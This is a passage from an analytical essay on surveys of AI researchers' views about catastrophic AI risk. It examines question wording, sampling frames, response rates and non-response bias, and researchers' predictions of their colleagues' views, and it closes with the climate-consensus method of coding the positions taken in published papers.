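| Ticked it on a list with no limit | 77% | O’Donovan and colleagues |
| Said they were extremely or very concerned | 70% | Pew Research Center |
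| Chose it as one of three top concerns | 22% | *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* |
| Named it, unprompted, as the greatest worry | 9% | O’Donovan and colleagues |

The samples and exact wording differ from row to row, so small differences mean nothing. The drop between the third and fourth rows matters because the question format changes there. In the first three rows, respondents could express concern about everything at once, whereas in the later rows, choosing one concern left fewer choices for others. A journalist who compares the misinformation figure at the top of this table with the existential risk figure at the bottom of a similar one will conclude that researchers care about 25 times as much about misinformation. On the open question, which used the same format for both concerns, the ratio was less than three to one.

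### Agreeing with a statement

Agree-or-disagree statements are even less demanding. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports that 77% of the 111 people surveyed agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Severin Field, who ran the survey, recruited safety researchers from a fellowship that also funded the study, but they were too few to have produced the result. They made up only about 9% of respondents, so even if all of them agreed, about 75% of the others must have agreed too.

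A better objection is that agreeing with the statement commits a researcher to very little. It doesn't specify how likely a catastrophe is, or what researchers should neglect in order to worry about it. In the same survey, 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, so at least 19% must have agreed with both statements. Some of them may think that less advanced systems could cause a catastrophe. Others may have shown acquiescence bias, the tendency to agree with whatever statement a questionnaire presents.

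That habit can't explain all the answers, because only 17% agreed that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time. The answers suggest that most respondents consider catastrophic risk a legitimate topic for AI researchers to think about, but not necessarily that they share the concern.

### Support for more safety research

Priority is harder to measure than agreement because it requires a comparison. Grace and colleagues asked 1,329 respondents how much society should prioritize AI safety research relative to how much it does now, and 70% wanted more. But someone who thinks society spends almost nothing on safety research can want more of it without ranking it above anything else.

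The definition of safety research was also broad, covering any work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI. Its examples included making algorithms easier to interpret, studying long-term existential risks and finding policies that spread the benefits of AI. Some respondents saw an extra example about measuring and reducing bias, which made no significant difference to their answers. A researcher who cares only about interpretable medical software and one who fears extinction would both have answered "more", so the 70% can't be counted as support for work on existential risk in particular.

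The questions about the alignment problem come closer to measuring priority. The questionnaire summarized an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then asked how important the problem is, how hard it is and how valuable it is to work on it today.

Respondents could call alignment very important without ranking it against other problems, and 54% rated it at least that highly. Only the top option, "among the most important problems in the field", implied a ranking, and 13% chose it. About 57% thought alignment harder or much harder than other problems in AI. This may partly explain why respondents didn't generally rate it more valuable to work on, since some researchers may think it is too early to work on a hard problem about future systems. The format probably also raised the importance ratings somewhat, because respondents had just read an argument for taking the problem seriously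 and none against.

The respondents also didn't agree that AI should slow down. When asked what speed of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose slower than the current speed, 38% chose faster and 27% chose no change. Putting the chance of catastrophe at 10% evidently doesn't determine which speed a researcher prefers.

### Weighing risks against benefits

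AI researchers are optimistic on balance, as people who think the concern about catastrophe is marginal often point out. In the London survey, Tech Brew reports, 54% said that AI has more benefits than risks, 33% that the two are about equal and 9% that the risks are greater. Among the experts Pew Research Center surveyed, 47% were more excited than concerned about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 15% were more concerned than excited. Yet 56% of the same experts worried more that the US government would regulate AI too little than too much.

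A question about the balance of risks and benefits can't show how large either one is. Someone who sees small benefits and no risks will give the same answer as someone who sees enormous benefits and serious risks. In *Scientists’ Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence*, Bao (2022) avoided this problem by asking about the two separately. In March and April 2022, 2,352 researchers at US institutions who had written AI-related papers rated how likely AI was to bring about each of ten outcomes, five good and five bad. Bao then used latent class analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of people with similar patterns of answers.

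The largest group, 41% of the researchers analyzed, expected both high benefits and high risks. Another 23% expected high benefits and lower risks, 21% expected the reverse, and the remaining 15% had weaker views. Across the whole sample, the benefit a researcher expected barely predicted the risk they expected. The size of the large ambivalent group seems reliable, since O'Donovan and colleagues give its share as 40.9% in the version that Bao and two co-authors published in 2025. The skeptical group, 21% here, is only 9.5% in that version, so its size depends a good deal on how the analyst divides up the answers.

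Bao's results are a reason not to assume that optimistic researchers are unworried, but they don't show how many researchers worry about catastrophe. The five risks on the survey's list were greater inequality, too much power for some people, threats to personal liberty, job losses and a change in what it means to be human. The survey also closed about seven months before ChatGPT's release.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 people for its report on the future of the field (AAAI, 2025). Two thirds were academics and about a fifth were students. According to O'Donovan and colleagues' summary, 77% gave priority to designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, and 23% to pursuing AGI directly. The first option is hard to reject because few people would argue for an unacceptable balance, and a respondent could choose it while thinking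 of biased hiring software, extinction, or no specific risk.

About 76% also thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. That answer is more directly relevant to catastrophic risk, since many of the feared scenarios involve very capable systems. But a researcher who doubts that scaling will produce such systems may expect another approach to succeed.

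## Who is surveyed and who replies

The organizers of a survey choose whom to invite, and the people they invite choose whether to answer. Both choices affect how common a concern appears to be, and collecting more replies does not cancel either effect. Three groups that received broadly similar questions about human extinction gave very different answers:

| Who answered | Date | What they estimated | Form of answer | Median |
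|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 authors at leading AI venues (Grace and colleagues) | October 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from future AI advances | Any percentage | 5% |
| 59 leaders in AI safety and existential risk | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Any percentage | 25% |
| 89 people at a public talk at Harvard (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*) | March 2026 | As in the first row, if AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded" | One of seven ranges | 40–60% |

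The surveys differed in wording, format and date as well as sampling frame, so the gaps between these medians don't measure the effect of the frame alone. The safety leaders were attending a summit on existential security, and their question did not mention AI, so they could also count nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. But it also had a deadline of 2100, which should have lowered their answers. The organizers published only the answers of those who agreed to share them.

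Such a group is likely to include a disproportionate number of highly concerned people, so its median of 25% is weak evidence about AI researchers in general. Estimates within the group ranged from 5% to 95%. Despite the high estimates, respondents did not make misaligned AI their top priority for extra money. On average, they leaned slightly towards spending less on the risk that misaligned AI takes over, and clearly towards spending more on the risk that people use AI to seize power.

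The Harvard audience had come to hear Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. About 180 people attended, and the results cover the 89 who completed a questionnaire both before and after the event. Only 9% of them were faculty or academic researchers. Before the talk, the median answer was in the middle of the seven ranges, which an unsure person might well choose. After about an hour of talk and discussion, the median rose to the 60–80% range.

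A second question at the same event allows a cleaner comparison because the organizers copied its wording from other polls. They asked whether people agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed, compared with 70% of US voters (July 2023) and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates (2024) in earlier polls. Any change in opinion between the polls was probably too small to explain a gap of more than 50 points between two groups at the same university.

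### One questionnaire, four groups of experts

The best evidence on sampling frames comes from Müller and Bostrom (2016), *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, which reports how four groups answered the same questionnaire between November 2012 and mid-2013. Respondents had to assume that machines will one day do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, the worst being "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

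| Group | Invited | Replied | Response rate | Mean chance of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 49% | 18% |
| Participants in conferences on artificial general intelligence | 111 | 72 | 65% | 24% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | about 250 | 26 | 10% | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited living AI authors | 100 | 29 | 29% | 8% |

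These groups were surveyed with the same wording at about the same time, yet one group's mean was four times another's. The two technical groups were small, so their exact means are uncertain, but both means were far below those of the two conference groups.

The table also shows the combined effect of the sampling frame and the response rate. People from the conferences on artificial general intelligence made up a fifth of those invited but 42% of those who replied, and they gave the highest estimates. Müller and Bostrom report an overall mean of 18%. Weighting each group by the number of people invited lowers the mean to about 12%, so differences in response rates account for about a third of the published figure.

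The larger recent surveys avoid this problem by drawing on lists of authors, which people can't join just by being interested in the topic. Grace and colleagues wrote to people who had published at one of six venues in 2022, and O'Donovan and colleagues wrote to people who had posted papers between January 2020 and February 2024. But neither list includes company researchers who don't publish. O'Donovan and colleagues expect this gap to widen as companies take over more of the research and keep more of it secret.

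### What counts as a response

O’Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 authors, picked at random from a list of 165,226. They report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the questionnaire. Stricter definitions give lower figures:

| What counts as a response | People | Share of those invited |
|---|---|---|
| Started the questionnaire | 7,595 | 7.6% |
| Finished it | 5,318 | 5.3% |
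| Finished it and entered the analysis | 4,260 | 4.3% |
| Wrote something in answer to the question about their greatest worry | 3,718 | 3.7% |

All four figures are correct. The 7.6% is based on a standard definition from the American Association for Public Opinion Research that counts partly completed questionnaires. The team analyzed only completed questionnaires, and excluded a fifth of those because the respondent had not clicked "yes" on the consent form.

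For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. Messages to 1,607 addresses failed, which left 18,459. The survey received 2,778 responses, a response rate of 15%.

AI Impacts compares its 15% response rate with 4% for the London survey, but the two figures use different definitions. The 15% includes anyone who answered at least one question, while the 4% includes only people whose answers were used in the analysis. Counting only people who finished, the rates were about 14% and 5.3%. The London team also divided by every address on its list, including any that didn't work. If 8% of its emails failed, as they did for AI Impacts, its completion rate would rise to 5.8%. AI Impacts' rate is still more than twice London's, but not nearly four times as high, as its comparison implies.

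Neither rate is unusual. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26% and an expected rate of around 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. But a normal response rate does not prevent bias. The error is the share of people who did not reply multiplied by the difference in opinion between those who replied and those who did not. If the two groups agree, the error is zero however few people reply. But if 38% of respondents and 28% of non-respondents hold a view, and 85% of people do not respond, the survey overstates support for that view by 8.5 percentage points.

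### How far the silent majority could move the result

Because the non-respondents' views are unknown, the safest approach is to calculate the lowest and highest possible values of the true share. For example, a survey might invite 1,000 researchers and get 150 replies, with 57 of the respondents (38%) seeing at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. The true share among all 1,000 could then be anywhere from 57 in 1,000 (5.7%), if none of the other 850 agree, to 907 in 1,000 (90.7%), if they all do.

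These bounds assume nothing about the non-respondents, but they are 85 points apart, which makes them almost useless. The usual margin of error covers only chance, which, with about 2,700 answers, would rarely move the 38% by more than two points in either direction. A larger sample would shrink that margin further, but the bounds would narrow only if a larger proportion of people replied.

Narrower limits require an assumption about how much likelier one side is to reply. Let *p* be the share of all invited researchers who hold the view, and *r* the share among those who reply. Suppose holders of the view are *k* times as likely to reply as everyone else. Among the replies, holders and non-holders then appear in the ratio *kp* to 1 − *p*, so

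*r* = *kp* / (*kp* + 1 − *p*)

and solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*r*/*k*) / (*r*/*k* + 1 − *r*).

The table applies this formula to two results from the 2023 survey: the 38% of respondents who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance, and the 58% who gave them at least a 5% chance.

| How many times likelier holders of the view are to reply (*k*) | True share giving at least 10% | True share giving at least 5% |
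|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% | 73% |
| 1 | 38% | 58% |
| 1.5 | 29% | 48% |
| 2 | 23% | 41% |
| 3 | 17% | 31% |

The first row covers the case where worried researchers are less likely to reply. For *k* = 2, about 24% of those who see at least a 10% chance must have replied, compared with 12% of the rest. For *k* = 3, the rates are 34% and 11%. Differences like these are possible, but they are large for a survey that pays everyone the same and does not announce its subject.

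The claim that a substantial minority of AI researchers take the risk seriously can withstand much more response bias than the claim that most of them put it at 5% or more. The median is 5% because slightly more than half of respondents answered 5% or higher. If researchers who hold that view were only 1.4 times as likely to reply as their colleagues, they would be a minority of those invited, and the true median would be below 5%. By contrast, 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance. Even if such researchers were three times as likely to reply as their colleagues (*k* = 3), they would still make up one in six of those invited.

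Differences in who replies are less likely to shift a small share by many percentage points. In the London survey, 3.4% of answers mentioned existential risk as the greatest worry. If people with that worry were half as likely to reply as others, the true figure would be 6.6%, and if they were a third as likely, just under 10%. The team did not pay respondents and acknowledges that people who like answering such questions probably don't represent all AI researchers. Still, the bias would have to be implausibly strong for existential risk to be most researchers' top worry and appear in so few answers.

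### Evidence about bias in the 2023 survey

AI Impacts argues that non-response did not inflate its risk figures much. Some of its evidence concerns all the results, and some only the median.

The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. People who didn't know the survey covered risk could hardly have declined because of it, which limits *k* for any threshold. But the emails included links to earlier surveys and some of the organizers' names and affiliations, so a curious recipient could have worked out that it covered risk. In 2022 Katja Grace tried different combinations of logos and affiliations, including those of organizations known for their work on AI risk, and found no systematic effect on response rates, though she says this was not a careful experiment.

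The $50 payment probably helped too. Grace and colleagues first tested it on two random groups of about 1,000 addresses each. The group offered money replied at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone. Like the vague invitation, payment should bring *k* closer to 1 for both figures, but we can't infer from either how close it gets.

About 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey, and 95% answered some version of the extinction question. Even if everyone who didn't answer that question would have given a probability below 10%, the shares giving 10% or more would fall by at most three percentage points. AI Impacts makes a similar calculation for the median and finds that it stays at 5%. So the results could not have changed much because skeptics quit when they saw the word "extinction". These figures are weaker evidence about the much larger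 number who never opened the survey, although AI Impacts reasons that if the subject put many people off, more of them would have quit on reaching it.

Its strongest argument, described earlier, is that people who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median of 5%, so committed worriers did not create the headline figure. But this finding cannot support the share of answers above 10%. If half of this group had answered exactly 5% and the other half 0%, their median could still be 5%, with no answers above 10%. Grace and colleagues' breakdown of answers above 10% doesn't help, because it contains the impossible figure mentioned earlier. Anyone could recalculate the breakdown from the anonymized answers.

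A rougher check covers both figures. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Most AI safety researchers who took part are presumably in that group, and AI Impacts thinks they were probably more likely to reply, since a few people wrote in to make sure that colleagues interested in safety had received an invitation. Even if everyone in the group gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance, removing them all would leave 31% of the remaining respondents giving at least 10%, and 53% giving at least 5%. Extra replies from safety researchers therefore can't explain most of either result.

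Some people also decline to respond because they dislike the subject. In 2024, AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link to explain why they hadn't taken part. Twelve did, and two of them mentioned harm they expected such research to cause, like drawing attention away from other problems. Twelve replies from tens of thousands of people are weak evidence. But if a tenth of all non-respondents had declined for such reasons, and none of them saw even a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, the 38% would fall to about 35% and the 58% to 53%.

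Grace and colleagues also looked up public information on random samples of 369 people who responded and 589 who did not. People in industry replied at 61% of the average rate, women at 66%, people with at least 1,000 citations at 69% and people in Asia at 84%. These gaps probably had little effect on the median for extinction or disempowerment. Respondents in industry and academia had the same median, and those who had studied in Asia had a higher one (10%), so more replies from Asia would if anything have raised the overall median. Women expected fewer extreme outcomes of either kind, but they made up only about a tenth of the people invited.

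Demographic checks cannot show whether people who replied to a survey hold different opinions from similar people who didn't. Two professors in Toronto with the same number of citations may differ in whether they worry about extinction, and only the worried one may have replied.

The combined evidence makes a *k* of 2 or more unlikely, but none of these checks could detect a *k* of 1.2 or 1.5.

### What other teams learned about non-respondents

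*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a late-2019 survey of researchers with papers at two leading machine-learning conferences. Of the 2,652 people contacted, 20% responded. Respondents were more junior than a random sample of 446 non-respondents. Their average h-index was 14.4, against 19.7 for non-respondents (a researcher with an h-index of 14 has 14 papers with at least 14 citations each). A third were still working on a PhD, compared with a fifth of non-respondents, and more of them worked in academia.

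The 2023 survey also under-represented highly cited researchers, so AI surveys seem to do this regularly. This probably has little effect on the risk figures, since senior respondents in 2023 did not differ much from the rest.

In 2019, respondents gave a median 2% chance to an extremely bad outcome. In 2016, authors from the same two conferences had given 5%. Some of the drop may be because the later survey mostly used a weaker definition of advanced AI, which required machines to do over 90% of economically relevant tasks rather than all of them. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that AI researchers' estimate stays at 5%.

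Müller and Bostrom tried to question non-respondents directly. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and well-known critic of AI, had refused to take part, calling the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. To find out whether others felt the same, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents at random and pressed them by personal email, and three replied. The comparison covered only when advanced AI would arrive, not views on catastrophe. It gave no sign that non-respondents expected later dates, but three replies are too few to rule that out.

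### Better ways to ask

AI Impacts suggests paying some people much more than $50 and seeing whether their answers differ. Suppose a higher payment, offered to a random group, doubled the response rate and the share giving at least a 10% chance fell from 38% to 30%. Only 22% of the additional respondents would then have given that answer, and the people who still refused might well be even less worried. If the share stayed at 38%, the case for a large bias would be much weaker. A cheaper check is to compare people who answer the first email with those who need several reminders, on the theory that reluctant respondents resemble non-respondents.

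When two surveys draw separate samples, a change in the result may reflect who replied rather than a change of mind. Asking the same people again solves this problem. Zhang and colleagues wrote again to all 352 respondents from 2016, but only 84 replied, and only 49 gave usable answers that the team could match to their earlier ones. Their combined forecast for advanced AI moved from 2062 to 2076, while the forecasts from separate samples barely moved. With only 49 people, chance could explain the difference.

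The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025, recruits people for three years of monthly surveys. It has more than 300 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy, along with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. A fixed panel can track changes of opinion well as long as few members leave. This panel is less suitable for estimating what share of AI researchers hold a view, because the institute chose the experts for their standing and decided how many to take from each profession. About a third of the experts work on policy. The first three rounds asked about AI's progress and its effects on society, not about the chance of catastrophe.

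Peter Vickers, who proposed the 95% standard for scientific facts, has tried to raise the response rate by having colleagues send the invitations and by keeping the survey short. Each member of his network emails the scientists at their own institution, asking them to rate a single statement, which takes about ten seconds. In the June 2023 trial, the statement was that science has put it beyond reasonable doubt that a virus causes COVID-19. Of the scientists invited, 6,807 (34%) answered.

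At that response rate, the worst-case bounds around a result of 38% would run from 13% to 79%, which is narrower than before but still very wide. More importantly, people with no interest in the subject have less reason to ignore a ten-second survey. A single statement about AI would have to include a threshold, such as a 10% chance of catastrophe this century, and could not show how opinion is spread on either side of it. The network would also need members inside AI companies who were willing to email their colleagues and whose employers allowed it.

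## What researchers think their colleagues believe

Suppose that 60 of the 100 researchers in a field privately think a danger is serious, but each of them guesses that only 20 colleagues agree. Many of them may then avoid the subject, and newcomers may conclude from the lack of papers that nobody is worried. In such a field, the concern has majority endorsement but little legitimacy. Social psychologists use the term "pluralistic ignorance" for cases where most members of a group privately hold a view that each of them thinks is rare.

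AI researchers who worry about existential risk may also keep quiet because they feel alone. A commenter on the forum post *four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* thought the way machine-learning researchers talk in public was very different from their answers to a survey, in which about half saw at least a 10% chance of existential catastrophe. Another commenter replied that worried researchers may just be more likely to answer surveys. Asking researchers what they think their colleagues believe (their second-order beliefs) can help separate the two explanations. If worried researchers are keeping quiet because they feel alone, they should underestimate how many colleagues share the worry.

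Michael and colleagues quote a similar suspicion from the philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers, who suggest that received wisdom in their field may depend less on what most people think than on "what most people think most people think". Authors could then keep presupposing a default view for readers who no longer hold it. In 2009 Bourget and Chalmers polled professional philosophers in the PhilPapers Survey and, in a separate metasurvey, asked philosophers to predict the results. As a group, philosophers were quite inaccurate about how common different views were in their profession.

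### How the NLP Community Metasurvey worked

Michael and colleagues copied the idea for their 2022 survey of language researchers, which they called the NLP Community Metasurvey. It covered 32 statements, and the procedure was the same for each:

1. Respondents read a statement of opinion, for example that the field focuses too much on scaling up its models.
2. They chose "agree", "weakly agree", "weakly disagree" or "disagree". There was no neutral option, and the instructions asked people on the fence to pick the side they leaned towards. Anyone who couldn't judge, or who thought the question made no sense, could opt out.
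3. At the end of each group of statements, they predicted what share of active NLP authors would agree at least weakly. They had five ranges to choose from: 0–20%, 20–40%, 40–60%, 60–80% and 80–100%.
4. The team averaged the predictions, counting each range as its midpoint, and compared the average with the share who actually agreed among those who took a side.

The team defined an active author as anyone with at least two papers in the previous three years at venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main professional body. It counted 6,323 active authors, of whom 327 (5%) took part. The team advertised the survey on Twitter, on mailing lists and at a conference, and wrote personally to some prolific authors, so the sample was not random. About 37% of respondents heard of the survey through Twitter, and 76% used the site to follow or discuss the field. People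 living in the United States made up 58% of respondents but 35% of ACL members, while those in the Asia-Pacific region made up 8% of respondents and 26% of members.

### Where the predictions were right and wrong

| Statement | Average prediction | Actual agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding AGI and its benefits and risks should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 56% | 58% |
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war | 37% | 36% |
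| Automation could plausibly change society this century as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 57% | 73% |
| NLP research will have a positive impact in future | 71% | 87% |
| NLP researchers should draw more on neighboring sciences | 53% | 82% |
| Scaled-up versions of existing methods could solve practically any important problem in NLP | 47% | 17% |

On catastrophe, the averages show no sign of pluralistic ignorance. About a third of respondents found a catastrophe on that scale plausible, and on average they expected about a third to do so. Only three of the 32 statements had lower predicted agreement, and only three had lower actual agreement, so respondents also had a good sense of how the view ranked. In mid-2022, a sizeable minority of NLP researchers held this view, and as a group, researchers knew that. This makes the view hard to describe as fringe, though the survey didn't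 ask whether people would accept a paper on the subject or hire someone who worked on it.

Researchers also knew that they were divided on AGI. Michael and colleagues conclude that people on either side should argue for their position rather than take it for granted when writing for a broad NLP audience. The 58% figure does not measure concern about catastrophe, because the statement mentioned benefits as well as risks.

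The scaling result shows how a view can seem far more mainstream than it is. Of those who took a side, 83% rejected the claim, but respondents as a whole expected an almost even split. Michael and colleagues suspect that public discussion of ever-larger models misled people about what the field thought. A journalist who judged opinion from that discussion could have overestimated support for the claim almost threefold.

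Support for drawing on neighboring sciences comes closest to pluralistic ignorance. Some 82% agreed, but only 11% of respondents picked the range that contained that figure. Michael and colleagues ask why there isn't more interdisciplinary work if so many people want it. They suggest that few researchers know how to get useful results that way, rather than that they feel outnumbered. Similarly, a shortage of papers on catastrophic risk might mean that researchers fear their colleagues' reactions, or that they can't think of a good experiment.

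### How much the predictions can show

The one- and two-point matches are partly luck, because respondents chose ranges rather than exact figures. If every respondent had known that 36% found a catastrophe plausible, they would all have chosen the 20–40% range, and the average prediction would have been the midpoint, 30%, instead of 37%. Perfect knowledge of the AGI figure would have produced an average of 50% instead of 56%. The error on scaling is far too large for the ranges to explain, because perfect knowledge would have produced an average of 10% and the actual average was 47%.

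People who have no idea what their colleagues think may also choose the middle range, which pulls the average prediction towards 50%. Average predictions for the 32 statements ran only from 35% to 73%, while actual agreement ran from 17% to 89%. So when an opinion divides the field in half, researchers will seem to know this even if everyone is guessing. This is a serious problem for the AGI result. It matters less for the catastrophe result, because the average prediction of 37% is near the bottom of the range of predictions, so respondents must have had some idea that the view was less popular than most.

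Individual predictions can also be far off even when their average is accurate. Michael and colleagues asked respondents how confident they were in their predictions. Those who were "completely confident" were the least accurate, missing by 20.9 percentage points on average, and those who were "slightly confident" were the most accurate, missing by 18.5. A senior colleague's certainty that nobody serious believes something therefore seems to be weak evidence that nobody does.

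An average prediction can hide a sizeable group whose guesses are much too low. On the question about government regulation of NLP, respondents predicted 35% agreement on average, not far from the actual 41%, but 31% of them chose the lowest range, 0–20%. If a similar group thought that almost nobody worried about catastrophe, its members might well have kept quiet, and the average would not have revealed it. A junior researcher choosing a topic acts on their own guess about colleagues' views, even if the average guess is accurate.

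Respondents predicted the views of all 6,323 active authors, but the "actual" figures come from the 327 who replied, so some apparent errors may be correct predictions about a population that the sample doesn't resemble. For instance, respondents predicted 61% agreement that private firms have too much influence, and agreement in the sample was well above that. But 73% of respondents were academics, of whom 82% agreed, compared with 58% of respondents in industry. Even so, industry would have to make up about seven eighths of the field for 61% to be right.

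The non-response formula given earlier can be used to check the other results too. The 47% prediction about scaling would be correct only if people who believed in scaling were less than a quarter as likely as everyone else to take part. That seems unlikely, even for a survey that spread through Twitter. A smaller difference in participation would undo the match on catastrophe. If people who found a catastrophe plausible were one and a half times as likely as everyone else to take part, the true share was about 27%, and respondents overestimated it by ten points. That would still not be pluralistic ignorance, which requires people to underestimate how common their view is.

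Michael and colleagues add that agreeing with a statement may be partly a way of taking sides. A respondent who thinks the field is too complacent might agree that catastrophe is plausible to push against the prevailing view. Respondents may also have read "plausible" in different ways. The team argues that these problems affect both predictions and answers, so comparing the two is still meaningful. This is mostly convincing, although a respondent who reads "plausible" as "likely" may not realize that colleagues read it as "possible", and will then underestimate how many of them agree.

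Second-order beliefs can sometimes help show who is right. In 2017 Drazen Prelec and two colleagues proposed choosing the answer that is more popular than people predict. Many people wrongly think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and they expect others to agree. Those who know it is Harrisburg also expect most people to say Philadelphia, so Harrisburg gets more votes than predicted. The method works when a well-informed minority knows the answer, but Michael and colleagues report more mixed results for predictions about the future. In any case, it can't settle the question of catastrophe, because that view was almost exactly as popular as respondents expected.

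### What AI researchers think of other people's concerns

AI Impacts included two questions about other people's views in its 2023 survey, and 671 respondents answered them. One asked how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when high-level machine intelligence will exist. Grace and colleagues report that 44% said "not much", 46% "a moderate amount" and 10% "a lot". Few respondents, then, saw themselves as outsiders on timing, but someone with ordinary views on timing may have unusual views on risk. Respondents also didn't have to say what they thought the typical view was, so we can't tell from their answers whether they had it right.

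The other question was how much of people's worry about future risks from AI comes from misunderstanding the research. In 2023, 55% answered "almost entirely" or "to a large extent", down from 59% in 2022. About 16% answered "not much" or "hardly at all".

This is compatible with the finding that 58% of respondents to the same survey gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. If the 671 resembled the full sample, at least 13% of respondents held both views. The question is about "people", and Grace and colleagues suggest that respondents had the general public in mind. The risks are also unspecified, so a researcher may think that most public fear comes from films about robot uprisings and still have a different, technical reason to worry.

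The answers may still help explain why researchers say little in public. If most researchers associate worry about AI with ignorance of the research, a colleague who voices that worry risks sounding ignorant, even if many others privately share it. Neither survey tested this, which would require asking respondents how they expect colleagues to react to someone who raises the subject.

### Predictions since 2022

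The metasurvey closed months before the release of ChatGPT, and several prominent researchers have since warned publicly about extinction from AI. Other researchers have learned from those warnings what some of their colleagues believe, and may have changed their own views. The 37% and 36% are best read as a record of one field in mid-2022.

Two more recent studies asked experts to predict each other's answers, about AI consciousness rather than catastrophe. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed 582 researchers from leading AI venues in May 2024. Some estimated the chance that AI systems would have subjective experience, the capacity to feel and perceive, by given dates. Their median answer for 2034 was 25%, but their median guess about their colleagues' answer was 50%. Others named the year by which the chance would reach 50%, and both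 their median answer and their median guess about their colleagues' answer were 2050.

The same community seemed to predict its own views badly in one format and perfectly in the other. The guess of 50% may be another case of people choosing the middle when they don't know. Researchers' estimates of their colleagues' views evidently depend on the form of the question as much as their own stated views do, so a new metasurvey on catastrophic risk would need to ask for predictions in more than one way.

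*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 people in early 2025 using similar questions. They included philosophers, forecasters and researchers who study whether computers could be conscious. Respondents predicted one another's answers fairly accurately, though their predictions were slightly low. Caviola and Saad had recruited them largely through research groups and professional contacts, so many probably knew one another's opinions already. Authors at the large AI conferences have far less information about their colleagues' views, and may have to infer them mainly from what those colleagues publish.

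## Counting the positions taken in published papers

Position coding means sorting a sample of papers by whether each one endorses a claim, rejects it or takes no position. It avoids some of the problems of surveys, because authors can't decline to take part and they wrote their papers before the count was planned. But researchers write papers to report results, and most papers take no position even on the best-established claims in their field. The outcome depends heavily on how the investigator treats these papers.

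### How the coding works

The method is most developed in research on climate change. The widely quoted figure that 97% of papers endorse human-caused warming comes from *Quantifying the Consensus on Anthropogenic Global Warming in the Scientific Literature* (Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues, 2013). The team, volunteers from the website Skeptical Science, worked in five steps:

1. They searched a database of journal articles for "global warming" or "global climate change" in papers from 1991 to 2011. After removing irrelevant papers and those without peer review or an abstract, they had 11,944.
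2. They defined the claim, that humans are causing global warming, and a seven-point scale. At one end were abstracts stating that humans are the main cause, and at the other were abstracts stating that humans cause less than half of the warming. Abstracts that didn't address the cause went in the middle. An abstract could also endorse the claim by implication, for example by recommending carbon storage in soil as a way to limit warming.
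3. Two volunteers rated each abstract separately, seeing only the title and text.
4. The team compared the ratings. The two raters disagreed about 33% of abstracts, and still disagreed about 16% after a chance to explain or change their ratings. A third person settled those.
5. The team divided the number of endorsing abstracts by the number that expressed any position.

Much of the raters' agreement on 67% of abstracts could have arisen by chance, because about two thirds of all abstracts ended up in the middle category. Two people assigning ratings at random, in the same proportions as the final results, would agree about 51% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common correction for chance, is the raters' improvement over chance as a fraction of the maximum possible improvement. Here it would be roughly (67 − 51) / (100 − 51), or 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement. However, few of the disagreements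 involved rejection, so they had little effect on the 97%.

### No dissent in 928 abstracts

The historian of science Naomi Oreskes had used a simpler version of the method in 2004. She examined 928 abstracts from 1993 to 2003 and found none that contradicted the view that most of the recent warming was probably due to greenhouse gases.

A sample with no dissenting papers doesn't prove that the literature has none. Steig (2004), in *Statistical analysis of consensus*, first wrote that finding none in a sample of 928 meant dissenting papers made up well below 0.1% of the total. A reader pointed out that if the share were exactly 0.1%, a random sample of that size would still miss them all about 40% of the time. Steig corrected the post and raised the limit to about 0.3%, a rate at which the chance of finding none is 6%.

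Oreskes also reported that 75% of the papers endorsed the consensus. When Cook and colleagues coded 894 papers from the same search and years, they found no dissent either, but only 28% of the papers endorsed the consensus. Oreskes had assumed that papers on the effects of climate change, or on ways to limit it, implicitly accepted that humans cause it, while Cook and colleagues looked for wording in the abstract that expressed a position.

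Raters can also differ over what counts as dissent. Schulte reported that 6% of 539 abstracts from 2004 to early 2007 rejected the climate consensus, six of them explicitly. Cook and colleagues found no explicit rejections among 529 papers from about the same period.

### One set of abstracts, five percentages

Cook and colleagues ended up with 3,896 endorsing abstracts, 78 rejecting ones and 7,930 with no position. They estimated that another 40 called the cause uncertain, after re-reading 1,000 of the silent abstracts and finding five. Different choices about what to count, and what to divide by, give very different results:

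| What counts as agreement | Abstracts included | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| An explicit statement that humans are the main cause | All 11,944 | 0.5% |
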